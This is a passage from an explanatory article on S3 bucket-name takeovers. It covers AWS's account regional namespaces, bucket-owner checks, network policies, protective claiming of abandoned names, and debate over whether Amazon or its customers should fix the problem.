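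To get this protection, a customer has to use the full suffix and select the account regional namespace when creating the bucket. Putting an account number in an ordinary global name doesn't stop strangers from claiming it. They could still claim CDK's staging buckets, whose names included both the account number and region.

The scheme has small drawbacks. S3 limits names to 63 characters, and the suffix for `us-east-1` uses 26 of them, leaving 37 for the customer. The name also reveals the account number, though AWS already treats that number as public. The feature launched in 37 regions at no extra charge, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026). It isn't available in Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates.

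AWS recommends the scheme as a security best practice but leaves the global namespace as the default and doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that many existing scripts create buckets under names without the suffix and would fail if S3 required it. Companies can require it themselves through a policy that blocks the creation of global buckets. AWS advises them to apply the policy to test and new accounts first and to production last, because enforcing it too early would disrupt teams that haven't migrated.

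Existing buckets keep their names and the risks that come with them, so an owner who wants the new protection has to move the files to a new bucket. AWS's migration guide, dated 24 April in AWS News Feed's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* (2026), advises most customers to just use the scheme for new buckets. Migration could even create new stale references, because the old bucket looks useless once its files have moved, and deleting it makes the name available to anyone.

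AWS doesn't appear to have published any adoption figures as of early December 2026. heise's *AWS S3* reported at launch that Terraform, a popular tool for creating cloud resources, didn't support the scheme yet. The later 3 Hops guide includes a Terraform example but says migrating established systems has little benefit. New buckets may therefore become safer fairly quickly while old names remain in use for many years. One Cloud Please also qualifies its own headline, calling the problem "dying, not dead".

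Google and Microsoft don't appear to have introduced an equivalent. Google comes closest by requiring customers to prove they own a domain before using it as a bucket name. That protection presumably lasts only as long as the customer keeps the domain, since a later owner could pass the same test.

Microsoft would need a different format from Amazon's, because Amazon's suffix alone exceeds Azure's 24-character limit on storage account names. Azure's existing delays on reuse by other tenants give owners some time to notice a mistake. Takeovers are also possible at smaller providers. Huawei Cloud's *Deleting a Bucket* says that another user can claim a deleted name once the service has released it, which takes about 30 minutes or longer.

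### Stating the expected owner

An author who can still change the software can have it verify the file's hash or signature and have S3 check who owns the bucket. AWS introduced this ownership check on 11 September 2020 (*Amazon S3 bucket owner condition helps to validate correct bucket ownership*). The program sends the expected owner's account number through a setting in AWS's programming tools or in the `x-amz-expected-bucket-owner` request header, and S3 returns "Access Denied" if the bucket belongs to a different account.

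The check works for every operation on stored files, according to AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition*. A program that copies a file between buckets has to state the expected owners of both the source and the destination. S3 ignores the expected-owner header when a program creates a bucket, so a tool that creates its own bucket must send the header with its first upload.

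The ownership check doesn't examine the file. If an intruder breaks into the correct account and replaces an installer, S3 will still approve the request, so the program needs a signature check as well.

A download script can add the ownership-check header, but a person who clicks an ordinary web link has no practical way to do so. AWS documents the header as part of S3's web interface and doesn't limit it to signed requests, so it should also work for an anonymous download from a public bucket. However, AWS's published examples use its own tools and don't show an anonymous request.

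A presigned link is an exception. Someone with access to the bucket signs a request in advance and sends the resulting link to another person or program. In *Presigned URLs should use Query parameters for Additional request parameters*, a user of AWS's tools for the Go programming language asked for the link to include the expected owner, in case a customer deleted a bucket and an attacker re-created it. Whoever received the link still had to add a header.

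AWS's developers later put the expected bucket owner's account number in the presigned link itself. Their change, *fix s3 expected bucket owner presigning*, writes the parameter's name in lower case so that S3 enforces it. Presigned links are temporary, so they can't replace a permanent download address in a manual.

Web pages have a similar problem with hashes. A site owner can include a script's expected hash in the page, and the browser will reject any other file, but this only suits scripts that don't change. In *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Ferdman and Nikiforakis (2025) cite an earlier study of tens of thousands of domains in which only 3% of scripts had fixed contents. They built a system that lets site owners set more flexible rules, such as which servers a script may come from, and blocks a script for all visitors if it breaks one. The system added a few hundred milliseconds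 to the first page load in tests based on 450 sites.

A flexible rule that looks for a change in the domain's registration or hosting company would miss a re-registered bucket, because the address still belongs to Amazon and the file still comes from Amazon's servers. To catch the takeover, a rule would have to examine the file or check the bucket's owner.

### Restricting which buckets a network can use

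An organisation that can't change an old program may still be able to control its connection to S3. AWS customers can write a policy that allows access only to buckets in listed accounts, using the `s3:ResourceAccount` condition. In AWS's example, an application can read from a company's shared account but not from an unknown third account. A request to a re-registered bucket would fail in the same way.

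The effect depends on where the customer applies the policy. A policy attached to a user or role covers requests signed with that identity, so it doesn't restrict anonymous downloads. A policy attached to a VPC endpoint, which connects a private network on AWS to S3, covers all requests that pass through the endpoint. AWS's sample policies show that this includes anonymous downloads, because they must include exceptions for some of Amazon's own update tools that download anonymously. An endpoint policy can therefore protect an old program without changing its code.

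Customers have to set this up themselves. A VPC endpoint allows access to any S3 bucket by default, according to cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* A strict policy can also break legitimate software. Amazon keeps Linux packages, patching tools and parts of container images in its own buckets, so administrators have to allow those buckets. AWS gives a similar warning about its Data Exchange service.

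Each exception should specify the owner's account as well as the bucket's name, or it will still apply after a re-registration.

The restriction also has gaps. AWS says one common kind of endpoint must be in the same region as the bucket, so a program might reach a bucket in another region over an ordinary internet connection. Laptops and office computers usually aren't on a private AWS network. For example, an endpoint policy would not have protected the travel company's agent.

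Google offers a similar restriction called VPC Service Controls, which blocks access to buckets outside a boundary the customer sets. Unit 42 recommends both companies' restrictions for stopping data from leaving an organisation, but cautions that Amazon's has limitations.

### Claiming names to protect them

Someone other than the former owner can protect an abandoned name by claiming it before an attacker does. Checkmarx did this after the bignum hijack, and watchTowr did it during its experiment. Claiming a known name takes only a few minutes and protects all the software that uses it, including programs whose authors have disappeared.

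Anyone trying to prevent a takeover must first find the bucket's name. watchTowr and Shudrak found thousands of abandoned buckets between them, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many remain. A public search will miss names that appear only in private scripts. This also hinders outside attackers, but not a former employee who remembers the name.

Whoever re-registers a deleted bucket to prevent a takeover has to keep it indefinitely, which is why watchTowr handed almost all of its buckets to AWS. They also receive whatever the old software sends, so the software's users have to trust a company they may never have heard of.

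A provider is better placed to sinkhole a name because it can refuse to let anyone create the bucket. AWS asks researchers to contact its security programme before starting this kind of research. Reporting names first would reduce the time that private data might go to a researcher, but would also prevent the researcher from measuring the traffic.

A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that Amazon could find abandoned buckets itself and lock their names automatically. This seems technically possible because Amazon's servers receive the failed requests. Amazon's main difficulty would be deciding which requests matter, since scanners and typing mistakes also produce requests for missing buckets. Another commenter doubted that Amazon had any commercial reason to try.

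### Who should fix the problem

watchTowr blames the way people treat internet infrastructure. In its view, cheap and easy registration has encouraged an "easy come, easy go" attitude, and people create buckets without considering how long others will depend on them. The company explicitly says that Amazon and S3 aren't the root cause. Harris told TechTarget that customers should expect any reference in code or documentation to last forever.

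Unit 42 puts more emphasis on design, describing globally unique names with no permanent link to an owner as an architectural flaw that several providers share. Its tests support this, since Microsoft's delay on reusing names limited the technique to a single tenant on Azure. Azure's customers probably aren't much more careful than Amazon's, so the provider's rules must account for at least part of the difference.

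AWS told The Record that its systems were "operating as expected" and that the problem arose when customers deleted buckets that other applications still used. It advised customers to put unique identifiers in bucket names and to make sure their applications refer only to buckets they own, as CyberScoop also reported.

That advice doesn't help much with the cases watchTowr found. Adding unique identifiers to new bucket names doesn't protect deleted buckets that software still references, and people who install a vendor's software have to download it from a bucket they don't own.

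AWS also pointed to its ownership check, which lets a program refuse a bucket after someone has reused the name. AWS told TechTarget that the check was designed to prevent unintended reuse of bucket names, but it does not prevent the reuse itself. Harris considered such checks irrelevant to watchTowr's findings. This is fair for old apps and links that nobody can update, but the check would stop the same attack on new software.

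Harris wants AWS to stop anyone from registering a bucket name that another customer has used. He says this would "entirely kill" the problem on S3. It would stop most future takeovers, but it couldn't undo past ones. To protect older names, AWS would also need a record of buckets deleted since S3 opened in 2006, and it hasn't said whether it has one.

Permanently retiring deleted bucket names would have drawbacks, as Harris acknowledges. A global name can move to another account only after its owner deletes the bucket, so a company that wanted to move a name between accounts after a merger would need a special transfer process. Developers who repeatedly create and delete a test bucket would need permission to reuse their own names. A vandal could also create and delete buckets with desirable names to make those names permanently unavailable.

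Retiring names can cause trouble long after a seemingly harmless decision. In the Hacker News discussion *Bucketsquatting is (finally) dead*, one commenter describes a colleague who had used his main work email address for an AWS account that the company later closed. AWS doesn't allow anyone to reuse such an address for a new account's main user, and the colleague could no longer use it to log in through the company's normal system. A mistaken bucket deletion could be just as hard to reverse if a rule retiring bucket names had no exception for the former owner.

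Providers already accept these drawbacks for some names. A commenter on Schneier's post reports that Google never allows anyone to reuse a deleted project ID, even the customer who created it. Amazon's new namespaces are less strict and reserve a deleted name for its old account. Applying Amazon's rule to global names would avoid some of the problems with permanent retirement, but transfers between accounts would still need a separate process. AWS didn't address Harris's proposal in its statements to TechTarget and The Record.

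Both explanations are partly right, but they lead to different remedies. More careful owners would abandon fewer bucket names, but they can't correct a deletion from 2015 or edit a stranger's script. A change by the provider could protect those old references without anyone having to find them. Schneier predicted in 2025 that the wider problem of software supply-chain security wouldn't be fixed because it would be difficult and expensive. Amazon has since made a substantial change for new buckets, but old ones still depend on their owners for protection.

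### Software that nobody maintains

The table assumes that nobody can change the program and that its bucket address is fixed.

| Defence | Who must act | Does it still work for unmaintained software? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the empty bucket | Bucket owner | Yes, if the owner hasn't deleted it and the account stays open |
| Search for references before deletion | Bucket owner | Only as a warning to keep the bucket; the owner can't correct the program |
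| Account regional namespace | Bucket owner | Only if the program already uses an address with the reserved suffix |
| Hash or signature check | Software author | Only if the author built it in and the trusted hash or key is outside the bucket |
| Expected-owner check | Software author | Only if the program already sends the owner's account number |
| Account restriction on the network | Organisation running the software | Yes, if all its S3 traffic passes through the restricted connection |
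| Protective claiming | Researcher or other volunteer | Yes, if the volunteer gets the name first and keeps it |
| Sinkholing | Storage provider | Yes, for names the provider knows about and continues to block |
| Retirement of all deleted names | Storage provider | It would for names still unclaimed, but AWS and Google haven't adopted it for ordinary bucket names |
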